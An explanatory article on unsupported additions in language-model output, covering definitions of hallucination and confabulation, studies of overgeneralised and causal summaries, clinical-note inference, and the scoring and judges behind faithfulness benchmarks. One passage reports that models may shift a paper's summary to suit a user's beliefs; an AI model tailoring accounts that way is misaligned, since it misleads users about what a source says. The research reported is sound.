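# How language models add invented explanations, figures and details to thinly sourced claims

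## What does it mean for a model to add to its source?

An unsupported addition is a statement in a language model's answer that its source text neither contains nor implies. Typically, a user gives the model a short report, asks for an explanation, and gets back a cause, a percentage or a date that the report lacks. The addition can be false, but it can also be true, which causes much of the confusion in this field. Researchers usually treat such statements as a kind of "hallucination", a word with no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

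### How a language model writes

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the prompt (the user's question and any accompanying documents) and on the weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training to make the model better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. The weights encode the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it would assign without the source.

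*Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against confusing the training objective with a deployed commercial chatbot, which has its own tools and settings. But the model still mixes material from the prompt with material from its weights, all in the same tone. As de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, nothing in the text records which is which.

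In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt alongside the question, and the model composes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this leaves the model's weights unchanged. The documents give the model a basis for its answer and make it easier to abstain, which means replying that the source or the model's knowledge is insufficient. But the model can still fill gaps in the documents with what it learned in training.

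### An example with four claims

In a hypothetical case, a user supplies one sentence, "4 of 30 patients who took supplement X said they slept better", and asks what X does for sleep. The model answers, "About 13% of patients slept better because of X, which raises evening melatonin, a hormone that is low in one in three adults over 60."

The user's sentence is the source, the text that the answer should be based on. In other cases the source might be a long document, retrieved pages, or things the user said earlier. This source is thin, which means it is too short, weak or incomplete to support the answer requested. A source supports a statement if a careful reader could conclude the statement from the source alone.

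By that test the 13% is fine. Four divided by thirty is 13.3%, and arithmetic on the source's own numbers adds nothing from outside. (A strict reader would object that the patients *said* they slept better and that the answer has dropped the word. That is a fair complaint, but the figure still follows.)

The source doesn't show that supplement X caused the better sleep. It mentions no comparison group, and in any thirty people a few will report better sleep whatever they took. The melatonin mechanism and the one-in-three figure appear nowhere in the source, and the figure isn't about supplement X or these patients. Only one of the answer's four claims is supported, and it is the least interesting. The three unsupported claims make the answer read like an explanation.

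All four are elaborations, meaning explanations, figures or details added to a claim. Elaboration can be legitimate, as the 13% figure is. The melatonin claim is an invented mechanism, an unsupported explanation of how or why something happens.

### Support and truth

Faithfulness is the degree to which a source supports an answer's statements, and factuality is the degree to which those statements are true. An answer can do well on either and badly on the other. For example, if a laboratory showed next year that X raises evening melatonin, the claim would be true, but the user's sentence would still not support it.

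*HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the deliberately silly example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. This one document can fill all four boxes.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports it** | "There was a Summer Olympics in 2024." | "The 2024 Games took place on Mars." |
| **The document does not support it** | "The 2024 Games took place in Paris." | "The 2024 Games took place in Tokyo." |

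If a document says the Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the faithful answer is Mars. Bang and colleagues count "Paris" as a hallucination, even though it is true. Most users would presumably want to know both what the document says and that it is wrong, but a test with a single score for "hallucination" can't account for that.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the difference in formulas. R is the reference text and c is any single claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

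- An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- An answer fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

A model can add a detail that its source doesn't support without contradicting the source. Tests of faithfulness and factual correctness give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. The results differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, because the answer then fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. When Valjakka and colleagues used language models to score other models' answers, most of the scoring models came closer to human labels of factual correctness when told to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

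The factual test depends on a trustworthy reference. Applied to the Mars document, it would mark "Paris" as wrong because "Paris" contradicts the document. The test is reasonable for quiz questions with known answers, which Valjakka and colleagues study, but it would be a poor rule for a document of unknown quality.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The older vocabulary comes from translation and summarisation, where there is always a source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that "hallucination" in machine translation first meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then applied the word to any part of a summary that the document does not support, excluding paraphrase and anything a reader could infer.

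They divide these errors into two kinds. Intrinsic errors misuse material that is in the document, and extrinsic errors bring in material from outside it. Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary had "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The name and the office are both in the article but the combination is not, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic. The date 2016, which appeared in one system's summary and in the journalist's own, is also extrinsic, even though it is correct.

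People who know a subject often add facts that their source doesn't contain. In 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, all three of the study's annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. Maynez and colleagues presumed those summaries to be factual. They argued that additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, as some knowledge of the game improves a sports report, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. When the summarization systems of 2020 added material from outside the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell a journalist's true addition, such as "2016", from a system's invented one, such as "Nigel".

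The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, later helped establish the definitions most people now learn, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. This intrinsic category is narrower than the original, since Goldsmith's article never denied that Khan had been mayor. The definitions also assume a single explicit input, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, but people ask chatbots many questions without attaching a document. One response was to sort errors by what they conflict with. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, divides them into factuality hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations.

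In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, which includes having no support in it, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat factuality as a separate problem, so a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. The melatonin mechanism is extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition but can count as intrinsic under Bang and colleagues', because the input does not support it. Anyone comparing scores for "extrinsic hallucination" across papers needs to check which definition each paper uses.

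Liu and colleagues try to combine all of this in one scheme. The evaluator first declares a reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source wins in a conflict. A hallucination is then a claim that is false in that world. Given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model that answers "he is fictional and has no real address" is wrong if the reference world is the passage, and right if it is reality. The scheme makes the definition clearer, but it fits additions less well, because it has three verdicts (true, false and unknown) and only "false" counts as hallucination. In one of their examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia two million inhabitants, and the verdict is "unknown". The melatonin mechanism is also "unknown" relative to the user's sentence, so it doesn't count as a hallucination unless the evaluator also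 stipulates that the source is complete. It would count if the test were simply whether the source supports the claim.

### Where "confabulation" comes from

Some writers prefer the word "confabulation", which comes from psychiatry. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described amnesic patients who made false statements about their lives that they believed were correct. He called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences", and Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later called them confabulation (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011, *Confabulations (I)*). The psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation an "honest lie".

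*Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient, Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. He has been married for thirty years and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months. Asked how he can have four children, he says they are adopted. He believes both answers. The second is more interesting here because Henry produced it to explain how the first could be true.

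Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that less than 5% of the confabulations in their group's studies were bizarre. Most of the rest drew on habits and repeated events, and a listener who did not know the patient's life could not have told them from memories. One patient, waiting for his own brain scan, told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and the radiologist did not suspect that this was false.

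Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" describes language models better than "hallucination", because a hallucination is a false perception, whereas models perceive nothing and make things up. De Boer and colleagues agree, but see a likeness only in observable behaviour, in that both patients and models fill gaps with coherent material. The mechanisms have little in common, since a model has no memories of its own life to retrieve wrongly and lacks the executive control that fails in some patients. De Boer and colleagues also don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats a mistake from its training data, because the model is then misinformed.

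Neurologists disagree about the gap-filling idea, though writers on AI seldom mention the dispute. Dalla Barba and La Corte regard the idea as refuted, because confabulating patients who are asked what they did on 13 March 1985 tend to answer, like anyone else, that they don't know. If a gap in memory were enough to cause invention, these patients should make up an answer.

A closer parallel in philosophy is the confabulated memory. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, holds that such a memory can happen to be true, but is still a confabulation because it does not depend in the right way on the past experience it seems to report. Similarly, the "2016" in the mayoral summary is correct but did not come from the document.

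In the broad sense, confabulation means filling a gap in knowledge with plausible invented content, without intent to deceive. Technical papers often use the word more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even when the instructions are identical. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) uses the word in the same way.

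Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" in nearly the opposite way. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings, and reserve the term for cases where the model never gets the answer right and never expresses doubt. If some rewording corrects the error, they call it a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation in the 2024 paper but a semantic illusion in the 2026 one, although Yarin Gal is an author of both.

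### Five kinds of addition

Additions can be sorted by what they contribute. The supplement answer adds a mechanism and a figure, and people add both when they bluff too. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), people answered questions they did not know the answers to. One invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from a type of American retirement account. Another said that a database command that combines rows splits a query into parallel parts. Both answers are wrong, but they use the vocabulary of their fields. Invented figures are common enough that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) has a category of test questions for them, which checks whether a model makes up a value missing from a supplied document.

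A circumstance is a detail of time, place, person or procedure, such as the "2016" in the mayoral summary. If the answer had also said that the patients took X an hour before bed, that would be a circumstance too.

Widening a claim's scope is harder to spot than inventing names or numbers, because it needs no new fact. "Supplement X helps older adults sleep" reuses the source's material but extends it from four people in one group to a whole population.

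The last kind of addition is a supporting authority: a study, an expert, an institution or a court case that the source does not mention. For supplement X, a model might add "according to a randomised trial". Farquhar and colleagues list fabricated legal precedents among the known failures of language models, and de Boer and colleagues list fabricated references. An invented authority also makes the other additions look as if somebody had already checked them.

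## What do models add when they summarise a real document?

A model summarising a complete, sound document has little need to invent facts, and the best recent models seldom seem to. More often, they make the document's claims stronger. Changing only a word or two can turn a result about one group of patients into a result about everyone with the disease, or an association into a cause.

### Wider conclusions

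Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 100 abstracts from general science journals, 100 abstracts from medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers tested the newer ones in March 2025.

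The researchers coded a text as "generalized" if its statements about results included a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A generic describes a whole category without a number or a limit, as in "parental warmth is protective". According to one abstract, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26-week period, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor who read only the summary might prescribe the drug for years or for weight loss, neither of which the abstract's conclusion supports.

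A result in the past tense describes only the people in the study, so putting it in the present tense makes a broader claim. In a coffee trial, caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of premature heartbeat. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, it "does not significantly increase" them, which a coffee drinker with a heart condition could take as reassurance. Turning a result into a recommendation goes further still. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". Researchers sometimes avoid giving such advice because they think their evidence is too weak.

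In the headline result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. These figures measure how many more summaries than original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained one. Under one of the prompts, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries did, an increase of 73. For DeepSeek, 46 summaries did, an increase of 26. Models also occasionally narrowed claims. Claude 2 narrowed 13 of 200 abstracts and broadened 10.

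Peters and Chin-Yee treat the Claude models as the exception because none differed significantly from the abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. That puts a lot of weight on a significance threshold. With a plain request, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries contained a generalised conclusion, as did 41 of ChatGPT-4.5's. The p-values were 0.064 and 0.047, so only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts counted as significant, even though the two results were nearly the same. The case for recommending Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger.

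For a human comparison, the researchers used NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise new papers for other experts. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this result doesn't mean "five times more likely", as people often repeat it. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, or about 2.7 times the experts' rate. The experts are also a demanding comparison because, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, press officers and marketing departments have more reason to hype a finding.

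Adding the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" to a prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 in 100 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they say this is untested. Summary length may also explain the result. One broad statement is enough to count a whole summary as generalized, so if the prompt led models to write more, they had more chances to include one.

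How much this matters depends on whether the broader claims were wrong, which the study did not assess. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that any wording broader than the abstract's counts as an overgeneralization. The category therefore includes some very mild edits as well as the dulaglutide summary. For instance, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence linking bariatric surgery to fewer cancers, but kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. Peters and Chin-Yee answer that a user who asks for a summary wants to know what the text says. That is a fair standard for faithfulness, but it doesn't show how many of the summaries would mislead anyone.

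*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a statement from Peters's employer, Utrecht University, misses this difference. It reports that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured how broad the models' conclusions were, so the statement claims more than the study supports.

### From correlation to cause

Peters and Chin-Yee had no category for causal claims when they coded the summaries. One abstract in their study reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers classed this as a change of tense, but the change of verb matters more because it implies that changing the habit will change the outcome. An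 association can't show that, since women who exercise may also be richer or have better medical care.

People act on such promises. The online publication Silicon Canals describes a well-known case in which analyses of the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after menopause to lower cardiovascular risk. Randomised trials later found the opposite, and only younger women benefited.

In an early test, models wrote headlines for abstracts that reported only correlations. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) reports that, when models were prompted to act as journalists, 28.9% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's headlines and 35.4% of GPT-4o mini's were causal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. An explicit warning in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation didn't help GPT-4o mini. It wrote slightly more causal headlines with the warning than when the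 abstract contained causal language.

The closest thing to a replication with 2026 models is a paper by Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, though most of it is about human authors. They examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single point in time and can rarely establish a cause. About 46% of the articles still used causal language in the title or abstract. A model that faithfully summarises such an abstract will repeat its overclaim, and no test of faithfulness will catch it.

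To separate copying from adding, the team prepared several versions of 28 abstracts. They gave them to 1,105 American graduates and to GPT-4.1, asked for summaries, and used a classifier to find the causal ones. Silicon Canals gives these rates:

| Version of the abstract | Causal summaries by people | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten in associational wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |
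| Original plus a note that the design cannot establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original plus the note and critical feedback labelled "AI" | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The rewritten version made no causal claim, so any causal claim in a summary of it was an unsupported addition. GPT-4.1 added one nine times in ten, and half the people did too. This suggests that the habit isn't unique to models, though Isch and colleagues caution that the two experiments answer different questions and don't rank models against humans. The note had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than the rewording did. The model seems to have followed an explicit statement about the study's limits but missed the same limits when only the verbs conveyed them.

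The team then ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each, with four prompts. Every model made unhedged causal claims at a higher rate than the abstracts did when given ordinary chatbot requests for plain language at the reading level of a 13-year-old, or for the real-world significance of a finding. A prompt that asked for caution lowered the average rate to 5.0%, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), describes models removing hedges and adding causes where the articles had reported only associations.

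Isch and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between summaries written from the full article and those written from the abstract alone, so the request seems to matter more than the amount of source text. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) uses "causal caution" to mean the tendency to withhold a causal judgement when the evidence is insufficient, and argues that helpfulness can suppress it. According to the University of Pennsylvania group's own page, *Narrative License*, models can also shift a summary to suit the user's attitudes and beliefs, so two people may get different accounts of the same paper.

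Asking for caution helped in this study, whereas asking for accuracy backfired in the earlier one. This may mean that a prompt has to name the particular error, but the two studies used different models and counted different things. A summary can be careful about causation and still present a finding about 80 students as one about people in general.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible reason why models broaden claims. Models in the study rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than laypeople and experts did. A model that treats a generic as more credible than people do may be less likely to keep the qualifiers.

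### Invented figures

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Claude to summarise a paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people living with mental health needs and one for asylum seekers and refugees, and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the summary included a claim that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, didn't look at memory and contains no such figure. The summary also got the year wrong.

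A teacher who believed the summary might rewrite a lesson plan around poems and quote an effect size to justify it. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. He says a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked".

This anecdote is one answer from one model, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the text of the paper or only its title. If he gave only the title, the model was relying on what it learned in training, and the case belongs with questions about things the model barely knows. He adds that in his own use outright inventions have become much rarer since then, and that he now sees overclaims, such as a correlation reported as a cause.

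More systematic evidence supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models with questions about papers on microbes and cancer and compared their answers with those of experts. Across 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no fabrications or misreadings, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 2 and GPT-5 Nano produced 7. In 62 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 added something useful that the experts had not mentioned, and the paper supported it every time.

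Zero errors in 75 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The task was also easier to get right than an open summary, such as an eighth-grade summary of why the paper matters, because a specific question about a paper's methods or limitations directs the model to a particular part of the text.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models' summaries contained fewer hallucinations than human reference summaries. These findings are compatible with the Journal Watch result because the human baselines differ, as do the errors counted. A strict test of support penalises human writers for adding true background that isn't in the source, as the BBC journalists did. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would not have counted a stray date as an error, but would have counted the omission of "in this trial". A model can therefore add fewer outside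 facts than human writers do and still be worse than expert authors at preserving the limits of a claim.

None of these studies counts invented mechanisms separately, but causal wording in a summary creates an opportunity to add one. If a summary reads "social media use causes anxiety", the natural next question is how it does so.

### Clinical notes and legitimate inference

In some professions, a good summary has to go beyond the source. After a consultation, doctors write a SOAP note, which records the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the assessment and the plan. If a patient describes burning pain after meals and daily ibuprofen use, the doctor may write down a probable ulcer, even if neither of them mentioned an ulcer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) argues that when a model drafts the note, evaluators should not score that kind of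 inference as hallucination.

Researchers had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultations in a range of specialties. A judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) then checked each claim in the notes against the transcript. When told to flag anything not directly stated, it marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. The rate fell to 9.1% when the researchers told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and "medically reasonable" inferences, and gave it access to databases of medical terms. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

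Part of that drop is uncontroversial. The strict judge had flagged "emesis" because the patient talked about vomiting, and "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril. Any careful reader would call both supported. Diagnoses are harder to judge. The paper sorts claims into five tiers. It accepts inferences, such as "likely" peptic ulcer disease from burning pain and antacid use, but not "speculated overreach", such as a family history of diabetes in a patient who reported none. Only the inferences are in dispute, but the paper doesn't report how much of the drop from 35% to 9% came from them and how much from synonyms.

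The agreement with human annotators is also weaker than it looks, because the paper compares averages, and two reviewers can each reject a tenth of the claims without rejecting any of the same ones.

The paper prints one transcript with its note, and the note includes two details that aren't in the printed transcript. The first is the patient's age, 54, which may have been in his chart or been removed from the transcript during anonymisation. The second is a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The model appears to have assumed a pack a day. A doctor judging his risk of lung disease would think he had reported that figure himself.

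The model also wrote "Alert, in no acute distress", which the paper defends as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript records no vital signs. A doctor who writes that phrase has looked at the patient, whereas the model had only the conversation and, presumably, a strong learned tendency to include the phrase in notes of this kind. The phrase may well be true of this man, but a colleague reading the note later will take it as an observation.

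The diagnosis has a similar problem. Under the paper's scheme, "likely" peptic ulcer disease is an acceptable inference, but the printed note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" with no qualifier, before any test result has come back. A reader could accept the inference and still object to the omission of "likely".

Clinical notes need some inference, since a note without a working diagnosis would be of little use. An evaluator with the transcript can check what was inferred, but the next doctor has only the note, in which the patient's words, a reasonable inference and an assumed pack a day all look alike. A few extra words would distinguish them. "Suspected peptic ulcer, inferred from daily ibuprofen and pain after meals" keeps the clinical reasoning and shows its basis. "Smoked for about fifteen years, amount not recorded" is less tidy than a pack-year figure, but the next doctor can see what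 to ask.

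## How is support by the source measured?

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to split an answer into single claims, check each one against the source, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. Older measures compared the wording of an answer with that of a reference text. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that a false statement can still score well on such measures, and the summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor could have done so.

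### From an answer to a score

A language model usually does the splitting. Its instructions ask for claims that each state one thing and make sense alone, so "it" becomes "supplement X". The supplement answer gives four:

1. About 13% of patients slept better.
2. Supplement X caused the better sleep.
3. Supplement X raises evening melatonin.
4. Evening melatonin is low in one in three adults over 60.

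An entailment model then compares each claim (the hypothesis) with the source (the premise). It sorts each pair into one of three classes: the source implies the claim (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Claims 2, 3 and 4 are neutral. For faithfulness, neutral and contradicted claims both count as unsupported. A judge model can also classify the claims this way by following written instructions.

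If R is the source and C is the set of claims in the answer, then:

faithfulness = (number of claims c in C for which R ⊨ c) ÷ (number of claims in C)

The supplement answer scores 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Citation scores use similar arithmetic, with the cited page as the source.

The score depends on how the splitter divides the sentence. The answer also says that melatonin is a hormone. If the splitter lists that as a fifth claim, the score falls to 0.2 because the user's sentence doesn't mention melatonin, even though the addition is harmless. If the splitter keeps "about 13% of patients slept better because of X" as one claim, nothing in the answer has full support and the score is 0. Two papers that use different splitters can therefore report different scores for identical text.

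The formula also gives every claim the same weight. Adding that melatonin is a hormone counts as much as adding that X works, so a ranking of models by how often they add things can differ from a ranking by how much harm the additions do.

### Scores per claim and per answer

Many benchmarks pass or fail each answer as a whole instead of using the fraction of its claims that are supported. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so this scoring favours short answers.

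Suppose one model writes answers of 5 claims each, and its sources support 95% of the claims. Another writes answers of 40 claims each, and its sources support 98%. If the errors are independent, the chance that every claim in an answer is supported is about 77% for the first model (0.95⁵) and 45% for the second (0.98⁴⁰).

| | Short answers (5 claims) | Long answers (40 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with support | 95% | 98% |
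| Answers with no unsupported claim | 77% | 45% |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The long-winded model does better on the first row and much worse on the second. The first row matters to someone who wants to quote a single sentence, and the second to a doctor about to file a whole note. The two kinds of rate can't be compared directly, so the 9.1% of claims that a judge flagged in the clinical notes doesn't mean that 9.1% of the notes had a problem.

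### The main benchmarks

Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation and hallucination detection, runs the best-known leaderboard. The leaderboard has tracked models since 2023 (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's equivalent, FACTS Grounding, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) revised it. Researchers test hallucination detectors on FaithBench and the older RAGTruth, which are collections of model outputs labelled by people.

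| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as an error | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, original | 1,000 articles to summarise | A summary that the detector scores below 0.5 | Vectara's detection model, HHEM |
| Vectara, renewed | Over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens | The same | The commercial version of HHEM |
| FACTS Grounding, first version | 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens | One ungrounded claim, or an answer that doesn't address the request | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
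| FACTS Grounding, second version | The same prompts | The same | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| FaithBench | Passages from Vectara's original leaderboard | Unsupported content, graded by how acceptable it is | Human annotators |
| RAGTruth | Documents or data to summarise or answer from | Unsupported or contradicted words | Human annotators |

Vectara updated its dataset in late 2025 because the top models had similar scores on the old one. About half of the new articles are difficult. One sample, from a technical manual, describes the pins that control how a chip starts up. In its prompt, Vectara tells the model to use only the passage, adds "Do not infer," and limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length.

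When the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. This ranking is strange if the leaderboard measures quality. Stronger models may do worse because they draw more conclusions from what they read, and the prompt forbids conclusions even when they follow from the passage. Small models may stay closer to the original wording. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are more useful for understanding the benchmark than for judging the models people use now.

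The same model can also get very different hallucination rates on different tests. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% on an August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which still used the original dataset. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used a newer judge, reports a rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o, about ten times as high. The articles and the judge both differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

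FACTS Grounding comes closer to showing the effect of changing the judges, because its prompts stayed the same between versions. A preview build of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the first version, according to the *FACTS Grounding* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects scores reported by developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% with the new judges, according to Cheng and colleagues. The builds may not be identical, but most of the drop probably came from the change of judges.

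### How often judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 answers that people had already labelled, 252 as grounded and 68 as not grounded. The precision and recall in the paper are enough to work out how many answers from each group each judge accepted.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
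| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half of the bad answers, and GPT-5 missed a third. Their rejections weren't reliable either. Human labels agreed with only 46 of GPT-5's 115 rejections.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The two judges matched the human label on 76% and 72% of answers, but a judge that passed everything would have matched it on 79%, because that share of the answers was labelled grounded. The researchers therefore chose judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that were right) with recall (the share of the answers of that kind that it found). Macro-F1 averages the scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, so the rarer ungrounded ones count equally. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100.

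These error rates limit what the leaderboard can show. If they held for every model, a model that never added anything would score about 78%, and one that added something to every answer would still score about 42%. The real error rates must vary from model to model, and the final score also fails evasive answers, so this arithmetic can't be used to correct the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 36.2%, below the supposed floor. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading score of 74.2% doesn't mean that it added something to a quarter of its answers. Cheng and colleagues say that their benchmarks leave "considerable headroom" for progress, but on grounding, some of that headroom is due to the judges' errors.

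The instructions given to a judge model matter as much as the choice of model. For the first version, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates with each of three models. GPT-4o passed 98% of ungrounded answers with one template and 18% with another, which included a double-check. The stricter template also rejected 39% of grounded answers. With the templates the researchers chose, GPT-4o still passed 32% of ungrounded answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%.

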